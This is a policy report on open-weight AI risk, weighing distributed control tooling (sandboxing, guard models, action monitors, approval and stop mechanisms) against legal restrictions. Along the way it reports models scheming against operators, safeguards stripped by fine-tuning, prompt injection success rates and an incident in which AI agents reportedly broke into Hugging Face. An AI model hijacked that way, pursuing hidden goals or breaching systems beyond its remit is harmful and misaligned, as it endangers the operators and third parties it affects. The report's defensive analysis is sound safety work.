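# Reducing the risk from open-weight AI: distributing control tools and restricting powerful models by law

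## Open weights and the two proposals

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to an input, such as a question. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking the organisation that trained it. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and customers can only send it requests and receive the answers.

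Releasing a model's weights openly lets researchers study it from the inside, lets a clinic keep patient data on its own premises, and lets people adapt the model to languages its developer neglected. It also removes most of the developer's ways of preventing harm after release. This report covers two proposals for dealing with that problem. The first is to give everyone who runs such models safety tools that contain a badly behaved model, and to make the tools easy enough that people use them. The second is to pass laws on powerful open models, or on those who release, host and run them. A commenter on a forum proposed the pair in early 2024 as a partial remedy for a situation he thought was mostly bad.

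### Open-weight and open-source

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out several stages between a closed model and a fully open one, with examples. Google gave outsiders no access to its Flamingo model. Midjourney offers its image generator only through a particular application. Anthropic lets other companies' software send requests to its models through an application programming interface (API), and OpenAI also lets customers use an API to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In all these cases the weights stay with the company. At the next stage developers release the weights, and a few also publish the training data and code.

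People often call any downloadable model "open source", and for most of them this is wrong. The term comes from software, where the Open Source Initiative's definition requires that anyone may use and change a program for any purpose, and that its source code comes in the form a programmer would want for changing it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, checked Meta's Llama 3.2 against that definition. The licence shuts out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and lists forbidden purposes. Meta could fix those faults by redrafting a few terms. The harder failing is that Meta keeps the training data to itself, so an outsider can fine-tune the model but cannot retrain it from the beginning or move it to a different architecture. (What ought to count as open source in AI is a dispute of its own.)

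Releasing Llama's weights without its training data stops outsiders from building a proper successor to the model. The safety benefit is limited, though, because they can still remove Llama's safeguards using only the weights.

### What a developer gives up

A developer cannot take back published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn the bad one. A site that stores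 the weights can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, but a determined person needs only one copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere. Repairs also reach only those who choose to install them.

Anyone with the weights can also change the model. Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and people running the model on their own hardware can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning removes these, and Nobel and colleagues put the cost for a dedicated bad actor at less than 200 dollars. In the November 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) reported that the sharing site Hugging Face had about 7,000 models whose makers had explicitly fine-tuned them to lack safeguards. Searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated"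 brings them up. This is a count of uploads, so it doesn't measure how many people use the models or for what. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. Developers can make tampering slower and more expensive, but Casper and colleagues hold that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data.

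After releasing a model's weights, the developer also cannot monitor how people use it. A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse in their requests and close accounts, but nobody can do this for a model running on a stranger's computer. This hampers the police and the developer, as well as researchers, who have to estimate the risks of open models without knowing how widely people use them or for what.

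### From developer to user

With a closed model, one company typically trains the model, keeps the weights, runs the model and monitors its use. Publishing the weights splits this work among parties who may never deal with one another. OpenAI is the developer of gpt-oss-120b because it trained the model and decided to release the weights. Hugging Face is a host, which stores weights for others to download. If a small firm downloads a copy to answer its customers' emails, the firm is the operator, because it runs the model and decides which files, accounts and tools the model can reach. If the firm has no suitable chips, it rents them from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. The customers who write in are the users. Often, another party between the host and the operator has altered the weights and uploaded the result as a derivative model.

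Many copies skip part of this chain. A hobbyist who runs a model on a powerful home computer is both operator and user, and needs no compute provider. Two friends can share a model on a hard drive without using a host.

Every precaution has to act on some party in the chain. A tool for containing a running model has to be used by the operator, because only the operator decides what the model can reach. A law can in principle bind any of the parties, though a handful of developers and large hosts are much easier to find than many thousands of operators. Assigning blame is also hard. Bengio and colleagues regard it as unclear who should be held responsible for harm when somebody has modified an open model for a harmful purpose. Casper and colleagues add that such models often pass through many parties in several jurisdictions, any of whom might have inserted a hidden flaw. *The 2026 Singapore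 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this spread across borders as a reason for rival countries to work on the problem together.

### Misuse, loss of control, and what "control" means

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with a model. Loss of control is harm from a model that acts against its operator's intentions and that the operator can't easily stop. An extreme form of loss of control begins with *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its operator doesn't share.

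Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies, because the operator is the danger in misuse but the first line of defence against loss of control. Misuse of open models is well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Specialists disagree about whether openness affects the risk of loss of control. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, deliberately leave it out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. That standard is fair, but the evidence would be slow to arrive because, as they acknowledge, decentralised release makes it hard to track where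 open models spread and what they do. A lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that an open model is safe than it would be for a closed one.

In AI safety, "control" means precautions that work even if the model is untrustworthy. Control tooling is software that applies these precautions to a running model by limiting, monitoring and recording what it does.

### The comment of 2024

*The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay from early 2024, argues that AI companies should apply control measures to their own most powerful models. A reader commented that open-weight models have so few options for control that they become catastrophically dangerous at a much lower level of capability than closed ones. The reply, apparently by co-author Ryan Greenblatt, agrees with most of this. He writes that control is unlikely to be enough if open models become powerful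 enough to transform the world.

He argues that when anyone can run a model, some copies will inevitably carry out a small to moderate number of arbitrarily bad actions, either because a person wants them to or because the model is scheming. If a few such actions are enough to cause a catastrophe, "we're absolutely in trouble". His example is a model that can easily create a catastrophic bioweapon without much computing power or skilled human help. He thinks it is still possible to limit the number of bad actions and use the time gained, and he makes four suggestions.

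The first concerns computing power. If a fairly small number of reasonable actors hold most of the world's AI chips and keep their own models under control, copies running elsewhere have only the remaining chips to run on. That limits how much those copies can do, and might stop rogue AIs or people from using AI to improve AI at explosive speed. It might also weaken the worst cyberattacks, if those depend on running very many copies at once.

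Second, careful actors can use their controlled AIs for applications that would otherwise be too dangerous. Third, people can try to spread easy-to-use control approaches widely and "possibly" pass related legal restrictions, which are the two proposals discussed here. Finally, operators can pool their observations to find out whether a given model is scheming, and take countermeasures if it is. Pooling makes particular sense for open-weight models because everyone who downloads a model starts from the same one, so a discovery about one copy is evidence about all the other unmodified copies.

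The third suggestion is a single sentence that leaves a lot open. Restrictions "related to" control approaches might mean a duty to use the tools, or a rule that only operators who use them may run certain models. Laws aimed at the release of weights, or at hosts, would go further than the sentence does. They are still worth considering, for a reason the original reader gave in the exchange that followed.

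One reader believed that a bad actor with a fine-tuned open model could kill billions of people for a five-figure sum. He thought that fine-tuning and running the model would take at most a single server with eight graphics chips, possibly ones sold for home computers, which no scheme for monitoring computing power would catch. Training a model from scratch, by contrast, takes huge numbers of machines and seems much easier to monitor. The person who replied agreed about the hardware. For models of realistic size, which he put at 0.1 to 100 trillion parameters, he thought it impossible to stop a technically competent adversary from doing a small amount of fine-tuning and running, with perhaps some hope at the very top of that range. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the danger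 among well-resourced actors. Concentrating chips in careful hands therefore restrains large operations but does little about small ones. The reader concluded that if a model would be dangerous in private hands, the time to intervene is before its release.

The comment also gives two conditional estimates of the probability that humans lose control or that more than a billion people die. The commenter put it at about 80 per cent if a model with open weights is scheming and is transformatively powerful by the essay's definition, and if techniques for making AI trustworthy are no better than they were in early 2024. He put it at about 20 per cent, with the weights still open, if somebody had found a "magic" solution to misalignment that anybody could apply easily and that kept working however capable models became. His actual probabilities lay between these figures, depending on how much of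 the technical problem gets solved, how misaligned models are by default and how governments respond.

Both figures are one person's guesses, made without a calculation, and neither is a forecast that such a model will exist. The second is perhaps more informative, because it is still one in five for a world in which every operator can fully trust their model. The most likely explanation is deliberate misuse, since he had just noted that the balance between attack and defence might make the situation unrecoverable even without scheming. He did not estimate how much the tools or the laws would change either figure.

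### Operators who take no precautions

The essay and most control research since then assume an organisation that wants to keep its AI under control and will make some effort to do so. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that open weights remove this assumption. The author expects even companies and governments caught in a race to keep some minimum of precautions, because they have the money and the motive, but the same cannot be assumed of every individual and organisation that builds on an open model. The post's extreme example is ChaosGPT, an April 2023 project in which an anonymous developer instructed a primitive AI agent to destroy humanity. Nothing came of it, but the author infers from the attempt that someone will probably try any use of AI agents that is possible.

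Before writing the post, the author had asked several researchers why they worried so little about this. Most answered that closed models would stay ahead. Trouble would therefore show up first inside a company, and the world would have time to stop the release of open models with the same abilities. The post offers four reasons for doubt:

- Companies have become more secretive and might not report what they find.
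- Researchers have no agreed standard for what would count as a serious warning, so even an honest report might start an argument and nothing else.
- Other developers might go on releasing models regardless, and a single powerful open model exposes the world to about the same risk as many.
- Governments have made no commitment to step in.

The author, who opposes regulating open models today, also thinks that worldwide restrictions would be extremely hard to enforce.

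The claim about operators seems logically right to me, and it matters for the first proposal because a control tool protects nobody if operators don't use it. The post has no data on how many operators wouldn't use it. Some careless operators are reckless or malicious, but many are probably just busy, and an easy tool could win those people over. "No plan" is also a little strong, since the comments under the essay that the post criticises already contained a thin outline of one.

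In the discussion below the post, a researcher who works on control techniques made two replies. First, any technique for reducing risk presupposes someone who wants to reduce it, so working on such techniques does not imply that researchers expect every developer to be careful. Second, the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have AIs that are controlled or aligned (wanting what their developers want), even if others run misaligned AIs with no safeguards. The controlled or aligned AIs can defend against attacks by the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources and in research. This second reply is close to the first two suggestions of 2024, and it means that safety would not require every operator to act responsibly.

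How reassuring this is depends partly on how far ahead closed models are. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates their lead at about six months. It argues that, if they are aligned, they could use that time to warn people and prepare a defence, after which defenders would have the advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, expects a longer lead. He thinks an open model released in 2028 might match the best closed model of early 2027, and that by then far more powerful AIs controlled by governments and companies would probably discover any group using it to build a bioweapon. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 follow-up to the 2025 post, quotes him and replies that this assumes a worldwide surveillance system, built within about two years, which few AI leaders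 are willing to advocate. It adds that there were already early signs of AI helping with bioweapons, but no superintelligences yet to defend against them.

The lead is also less solid than it looks. A commenter on the 2025 post gave the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers published about a thousand worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, which anybody could use to cheaply turn the old model into one that reasons at length. Nobody could have done this when the model was released. A model that passes every test on the day its weights are released may therefore acquire dangerous abilities later, when people who kept a copy learn methods discovered at the frontier.

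The kind of harm matters at least as much as the timing. Another commenter observed that open weights give weak actors a model but no chips to run it on, but that very little computing is needed to produce clear instructions for a dangerous weapon and some help correcting laboratory errors. I expect controlled AIs with most of the world's chips to do well against an uncontrolled AI that is trying to accumulate money or break into thousands of systems, because it would have to compete with them for a long time with far fewer resources. A person who needs only a few good answers from a model on a private server doesn't have to compete with them.

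## Working out which harms and which users each measure can reach

Before choosing between tools and laws, a policymaker needs to know who would be running the model when the harm happens and whether that person wants it. Operators fall roughly into three groups. Careful operators look for precautions and keep using them. Careless operators would accept a precaution that required almost nothing of them, but won't look for one. Malicious operators intend harm and will remove any precaution that hinders them. Combining each group with each of two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control, gives six cases.

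| Operator | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Tools help against customers and intruders who want to misuse the model. Law adds little. | Tools help most here. Law adds little. |
| Careless | Both can help: tools that run by default, and law where the operator is a business that an inspector can find. | Both can help, on the same conditions. |
| Malicious | Tools fail. Law can help before release, and afterwards only through hosts, compute providers and the police. | Tools help slightly, since criminals also want obedient models. Law can help before release. Afterwards neither does much. |

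Even if an operator is honest and careful, a customer may misuse its model, or a stranger may hide instructions in an email that the model will read. The second method, called prompt injection, makes the model work for the stranger. Software that screens incoming text or limits what the model can access reduces the damage.

Careless operators are more exposed to this because many of them will run a model exactly as it arrives. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tested models as agents and found the open ones generally easier to manipulate, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Prompt injection succeeded against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. Not all open models are this weak. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026 by the US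 government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on that open Chinese model, though an automated search for new attacks broke it sooner than it broke closed American models. A careless operator's risk therefore depends a good deal on which model they download.

A legal duty to use control tools would affect some careless operators more than others. It might change what a clinic does, because inspectors can find the clinic and it has a reputation to lose. But inspectors would probably never hear of a hobbyist running the same model at home.

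Some control tools are useful even to users in the malicious row. A ransomware gang doesn't want its AI agent to ignore orders or attack unintended targets, so it has a reason to adopt tools that keep the agent obedient, while leaving out those that block attacks. The tools it adopts would make loss of control a little less likely, but they would also make the gang's misuse more effective.

### Safeguards that the operator can remove

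The measures would do more against malicious operators if developers could build lasting protections into the weights, but so far they can't. A malicious operator doesn't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because others have already done so and shared the results. Casper put the number of these openly listed models at about 7,000 in a November 2025 talk.

Developers have tried to train models to resist tampering, with poor results. In the same talk, Casper said that the best methods applied after a model's main training withstand a few dozen, or at most a couple of hundred, steps of hostile fine-tuning. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, about ten times better in one project on biological hazards, because a model can't easily be made to produce knowledge it never learned. Casper and colleagues report that this seems to work for whole fields of science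 but not for simpler behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Users often don't need to remove a model's safeguards to get harmful help. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on a browser component and weren't framed as openly malicious.

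### What an open release adds

Removable safeguards are a problem only if the model lets people cause harm they couldn't already cause. Marginal risk is the risk an open release adds beyond that already posed by closed models, earlier open models and other sources, such as textbooks and hired experts.

The most direct way to estimate how much a new model helps its users would be to give it to one group, give a comparable group the same resources without it, set both the same task and compare the results. Such trials are slow, and nobody can ethically run one on a real attack. Evaluators therefore mostly test models alone and compare their scores. The scores show what a model can do, but someone still has to judge how much a particular kind of person would gain from it.

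Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, shows how much the assessment of a model depends on which other models serve as the baseline. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, reached step 11 on average. The strongest American closed models averaged 28.5 steps.

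Compared with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 clearly adds something. Compared with the best closed models it seems to add nothing, since they are far more capable. That second comparison misleads, however, because the evaluators had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards in order to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with filters in place and a company that can close accounts. A criminal choosing between them might find the weaker open model more useful. For misuse, then, a fair baseline is what a malicious person can actually get out of a closed model, which is less than the model's test score suggests. (The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so one success in ten says little about a well-guarded company.)

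Comparing each release only with the one before can also miss a gradual build-up. Each new model may add too little to justify stopping it, while ten such models together add a great deal. An assessor can guard against this by also comparing every later release with a fixed baseline, such as what open models could do on a given date.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Much of the argument about marginal risk depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Evaluators usually measure this gap in months, by finding how long ago the best closed models performed as well as a given open model does now.

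In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI put the average lag of open models behind closed ones at four months. On its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the leading open models had trailed by an average of 8 points since January. Epoch compares this gap with the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Points and months don't convert neatly into each other because closed models improve in jumps.

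CAISI uses a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the students are models. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $\delta$, the probability that the model solves the task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

The values of $\theta$ and $\delta$ are then chosen to best fit the results from many models on many tasks. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation gave the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and gave 1,260 to GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference means about fourteen times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was released about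 eight months earlier.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured only cyber abilities. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks of the kind a security specialist would do, from novice to expert level. It also used simulated networks, including the 32-step one. On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier; on the long attack, it matched one released a little under seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it has far fewer networks than tasks. In 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

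| Evaluator and date | Open model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models since January | General | About 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months, by release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months, by release dates |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, separate tasks | 5 months |
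| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, separate tasks and long attacks | 4 to 7 months |

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber abilities, based its overall estimate on a single benchmark, and gave no lag in months. More recently, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) measured how far GLM-5.3 lagged. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag given for "open models" is always that of the best one or two, and a typical open model is further behind.

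### Why the figures differ

Developers choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with closed models about two months old. CAISI, using a set of benchmarks it had fixed in advance, found a lag of eight months. On a public test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has kept private, they scored 44 and 78. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and questions from such tests leak into training data. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares lags on separate sets of public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

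The same post explains that tests can also make an open model look worse than it is. People who run private tests often use an outside company to serve the model, and that company may serve it badly. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on servers it rented and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

Even within one field, the ranking of models depends on the task. In November 2026 the security firm A Security had seven models look for flaws planted in web applications built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, found 93 per cent of them per run, more than any of the five closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test described in the blog post *php2shell*, the security firm Hacktron gave some of the same models a working attack on the web language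 PHP and asked them to adapt it to a new target. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about six hours, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never got through the first stage. Both firms sell AI security services and both tests were narrow, so neither test settles how large the gap between open and closed models is, and a policymaker who read about only one would have a badly wrong idea of it.

The evaluators also differ in which models they compare. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, which at present is nearly the same as comparing open models with closed ones. Its May chart includes only publicly released models, so the lag it shows doesn't reflect any stronger model that a company offers only to a few selected customers.

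The AISI and CAISI cyber results are the most useful for a decision about hacking risk because they measure hacking ability on tests that the developer did not choose. They do not cover biology, as AISI notes about its own figures. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did, but the test did not measure whether the answers were right.

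### The warning that a gap gives

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, defenders have some months before anyone can download a model with the same ability and no working safeguards. In April 2026 AISI saw two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began. Adding the lag of four to seven months gives a period from August to November 2026 in which open models might have matched them. AISI doesn't predict this, because a lag measured before a jump doesn't show how long it takes to copy the jump.

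In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their warning as an acceptance that nobody can now restrict offensive AI abilities to well-meaning users.

A few months is enough to repair some software and brief hospitals and banks, but seldom enough to pass a law. If a legislature starts drafting when a closed model gains a dangerous ability, open models will probably have it before the law is finished, so the warning is most valuable to a government whose regulator can already act. The warning also depends on closed developers testing for the ability and reporting what they find, which they might not do, as the 2025 LessWrong post objected.

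Defenders may have less time than the lag suggests. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly 1,000 dollars each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Because a published fix can supply the information needed for an attack, the relevant period runs from its publication until users install it. Hacktron notes that some organisations leave known flaws open for months or years.

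### Harm so far

The best-documented harm from open models is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper reports that, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such images, offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, without moderation or detection. This is misuse by malicious operators, and control tools can't help because the offenders would have to install them. A law that covers only the most powerful models would miss this harm too, because these image generators run on home computers and are far less powerful than frontier models.

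The evidence is much thinner for serious hacking. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. But Hacktron wrote in late October 2026 that it had not seen open models produce complete attacks comparable to those researchers were producing with closed models. Days after researchers disclosed the PHP flaw, there was plenty of scanning for vulnerable servers but no convincing public evidence of mass break-ins. This is one firm's impression, and Hacktron also offers another explanation for the apparent lack of mass break-ins: stolen data is hard to sell and hackers go to prison.

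Public records probably also undercount crimes committed with open models, because investigators who see the damage may never learn whether the criminals used a model, or which one.

The most prominent loss-of-control incident of 2026 involved a closed developer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The incident shows that restricting open models would take a tool from defenders as well as attackers, but it doesn't show which side would lose more.

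### Who can run the largest models

So far, "anyone can run it" has meant anyone with suitable hardware. Most people don't have the hardware to run the largest models, and we can work out roughly who they are with simple arithmetic.

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up a model's weights. Developers often compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, which costs little in quality. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*. The weights alone therefore need

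$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \text{ TB}$$

A good consumer graphics card has 24 GB of memory, so eight of them hold 192 GB. Dividing by half a byte gives the largest model that fits:

$$\frac{192 \times 10^{9} \text{ bytes}}{0.5 \text{ bytes}} = 384 \times 10^{9} \text{ parameters}$$

That is 384 billion parameters, about a seventh of Kimi K3, and the true limit is lower because the cards also need memory for the text the model is working on. Holding Kimi K3's weights would take 59 such cards. The actual files are somewhat larger than the estimate, at about 1.56 TB, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised AI chips for serving the model, and says that the model is open but most people who have a copy can't run it.

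So it seems that governments, companies and well-funded universities can run Kimi K3 on their own machines, but a hobbyist or a lone criminal can't. But Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, has 235 billion parameters and needs about 118 GB at 4 bits, so it fits easily on the eight cards. It scores 145.8 on Epoch's index, close to the 146.7 of Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro from the month before, though well below GPT-5.5's 158.2.

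These limits don't hold for long. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer cards matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. The arithmetic also holds only if all the weights sit in the cards' own memory. Software can keep some of them in a computer's ordinary memory instead, which makes the model much slower. The delay would make this impractical for a business serving thousands of customers, but it hardly matters to someone who wants a few answers and can wait overnight.

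In the 2024 exchange, a reader asked whether anyone had a concrete plan for monitoring eight consumer cards. The commenter, who already had doubts, replied that monitoring might also have to cover people's MacBooks, which would be very expensive. He was surely right that nobody can monitor the machines themselves. He saw some hope for models of about 100 trillion parameters, whose weights would take up 50 TB by the same arithmetic. Kimi K3 is far smaller and already too big for the eight cards, so size starts to exclude home users at a lower parameter count than he suggested.

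Users also don't have to own the hardware, because they can rent a server by the hour or pay per answer to use a model that a company already runs. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A provider that checks its customers' identities can refuse service or hand over records, so laws can still reach the very largest models through providers after release. A malicious user no longer needs a provider once a model of similar ability fits on a home computer.

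## Assembling control tools that an ordinary operator can run

Most of the operators whom control tools can help, careful or careless, know little about AI safety. For example, a small firm might download an open model to answer customers' emails and run it as an agent, which means the model can act through other software as well as write text. The agent might look up orders, send replies and issue small refunds. One employee looks after the firm's computers, among other duties. A package of control tools is usable if that employee can set it up in a few days and then keep it running in well under an hour a day.

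### What the package contains

Giving the agent few powers takes fewer resources than any other protection. The email agent needs one inbox and the order records, but not the payroll or the password to the firm's website. Ordinary account permissions can enforce this. They work whatever the model is trying to do and however cleverly a customer has tricked it, so they reduce harm from both misuse and loss of control. They use no extra computing power and cause no delay, though they take a few hours of thought to set up. They also make the agent less useful, which tempts operators to loosen them.

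The agent also needs an isolated place to run. A container is a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. A virtual machine imitates a separate computer and isolates the agent more strongly. With either, the operator can block all internet traffic except to the few addresses the agent needs. Isolation mainly addresses loss of control, though it also limits what a stranger gains by hijacking the agent. It barely slows the agent, but someone has to set it up and keep the list of addresses current. A capable model may also find a flaw in the software that confines it.

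A guard model is a separate model that classifies the main model's inputs or outputs as acceptable or not. It mostly addresses misuse by customers, such as a request for help with fraud, and it may catch instructions hidden in an email. Every check takes time and computing power. Artificial Analysis, in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, notes that a check on incoming text can run alongside the main model, but an answer may have to be held back until the guard has checked it. Superagent, on its page *Models*, advertises delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds for its own small guard models. Careful checking takes more computing power. OpenAI, in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), reports that safety checks by a reasoning model took up to 16 per cent of all computing power in some of its launches.

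An agent can take a harmful action while producing harmless-looking text, so the operator also needs to monitor which commands it runs, which files it opens and whom it contacts. Such monitoring addresses loss of control and hijacking. Simple rules, such as an alarm after 20 refunds in an hour, cost almost nothing to run. A model that reads every action costs about as much per action as a guard model does per message. With either method, a person has to check the alarms.

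The software can require a person's approval before steps that are hard to reverse, such as a large payment or an email to every customer. Approval works against both kinds of harm, but it takes staff time, and a request made at two in the morning has to wait until somebody arrives at work. People who receive dozens of requests a day start approving them unread, so the list of steps that need approval should be short.

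Logs let the firm find out afterwards what the agent did, but they don't prevent anything by themselves. Operators who wanted to pool their observations about a model would also have to share their logs. The agent must not be able to alter them. Storage is cheap, but an email agent's logs are full of customers' personal data, which the firm has to protect.

Finally, the operator needs a way to stop the agent. A proper stop ends the agent's program and cancels every password and access key it held, because other programs it started may still be running and its passwords may still work elsewhere. This costs almost nothing to build, but someone has to be available to use it, and it leaves some jobs half finished.

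### What an operator can download

Operating systems and cloud services already include permissions, isolation, logs and stop commands, and an administrator who has never worked with AI may know how to configure them. The tools made specifically for AI are mostly guard models and, more recently, monitors for agents.

| Tool | Maintainer | Size, in billions of parameters | Licence | What it checks |
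|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 | Apache 2.0 | Text, against a policy the operator writes |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 | Meta's own | Text and images, against a list of hazards |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2 or 9 | Google's own | Text, against a safety guideline |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8 | Apache 2.0 | Text, against criteria the operator writes |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 | Apache 2.0 | Text, as safe, unsafe or controversial |
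| AgentDoG | A research team | 4, 7 or 8 | Openly released | The whole course of an agent's actions |
| TS-Guard | An individual account | 7.6 | Apache 2.0 | Each action, before the agent carries it out |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the tool. Meta and Google attach their own conditions.

Most of these models are small. At half a byte per parameter, a guard with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming card. TechInformed reports that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a 16 GB card. The larger one needs a single H100, a data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. A firm that already has hardware for a large open model can probably afford a guard as well.

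Starting a guard is also easy. Ollama, in *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), gives a single command that downloads and runs the model. But before it protects anything, the employee still has to route every message through it, decide what happens when it flags one and, for gpt-oss-safeguard, write the policy it applies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* helps with writing the policy. OpenAI prepared the guide with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which Maginative, in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, describes as a 27-million-dollar non-profit that builds open safety software for platforms without access to commercial moderation tools.

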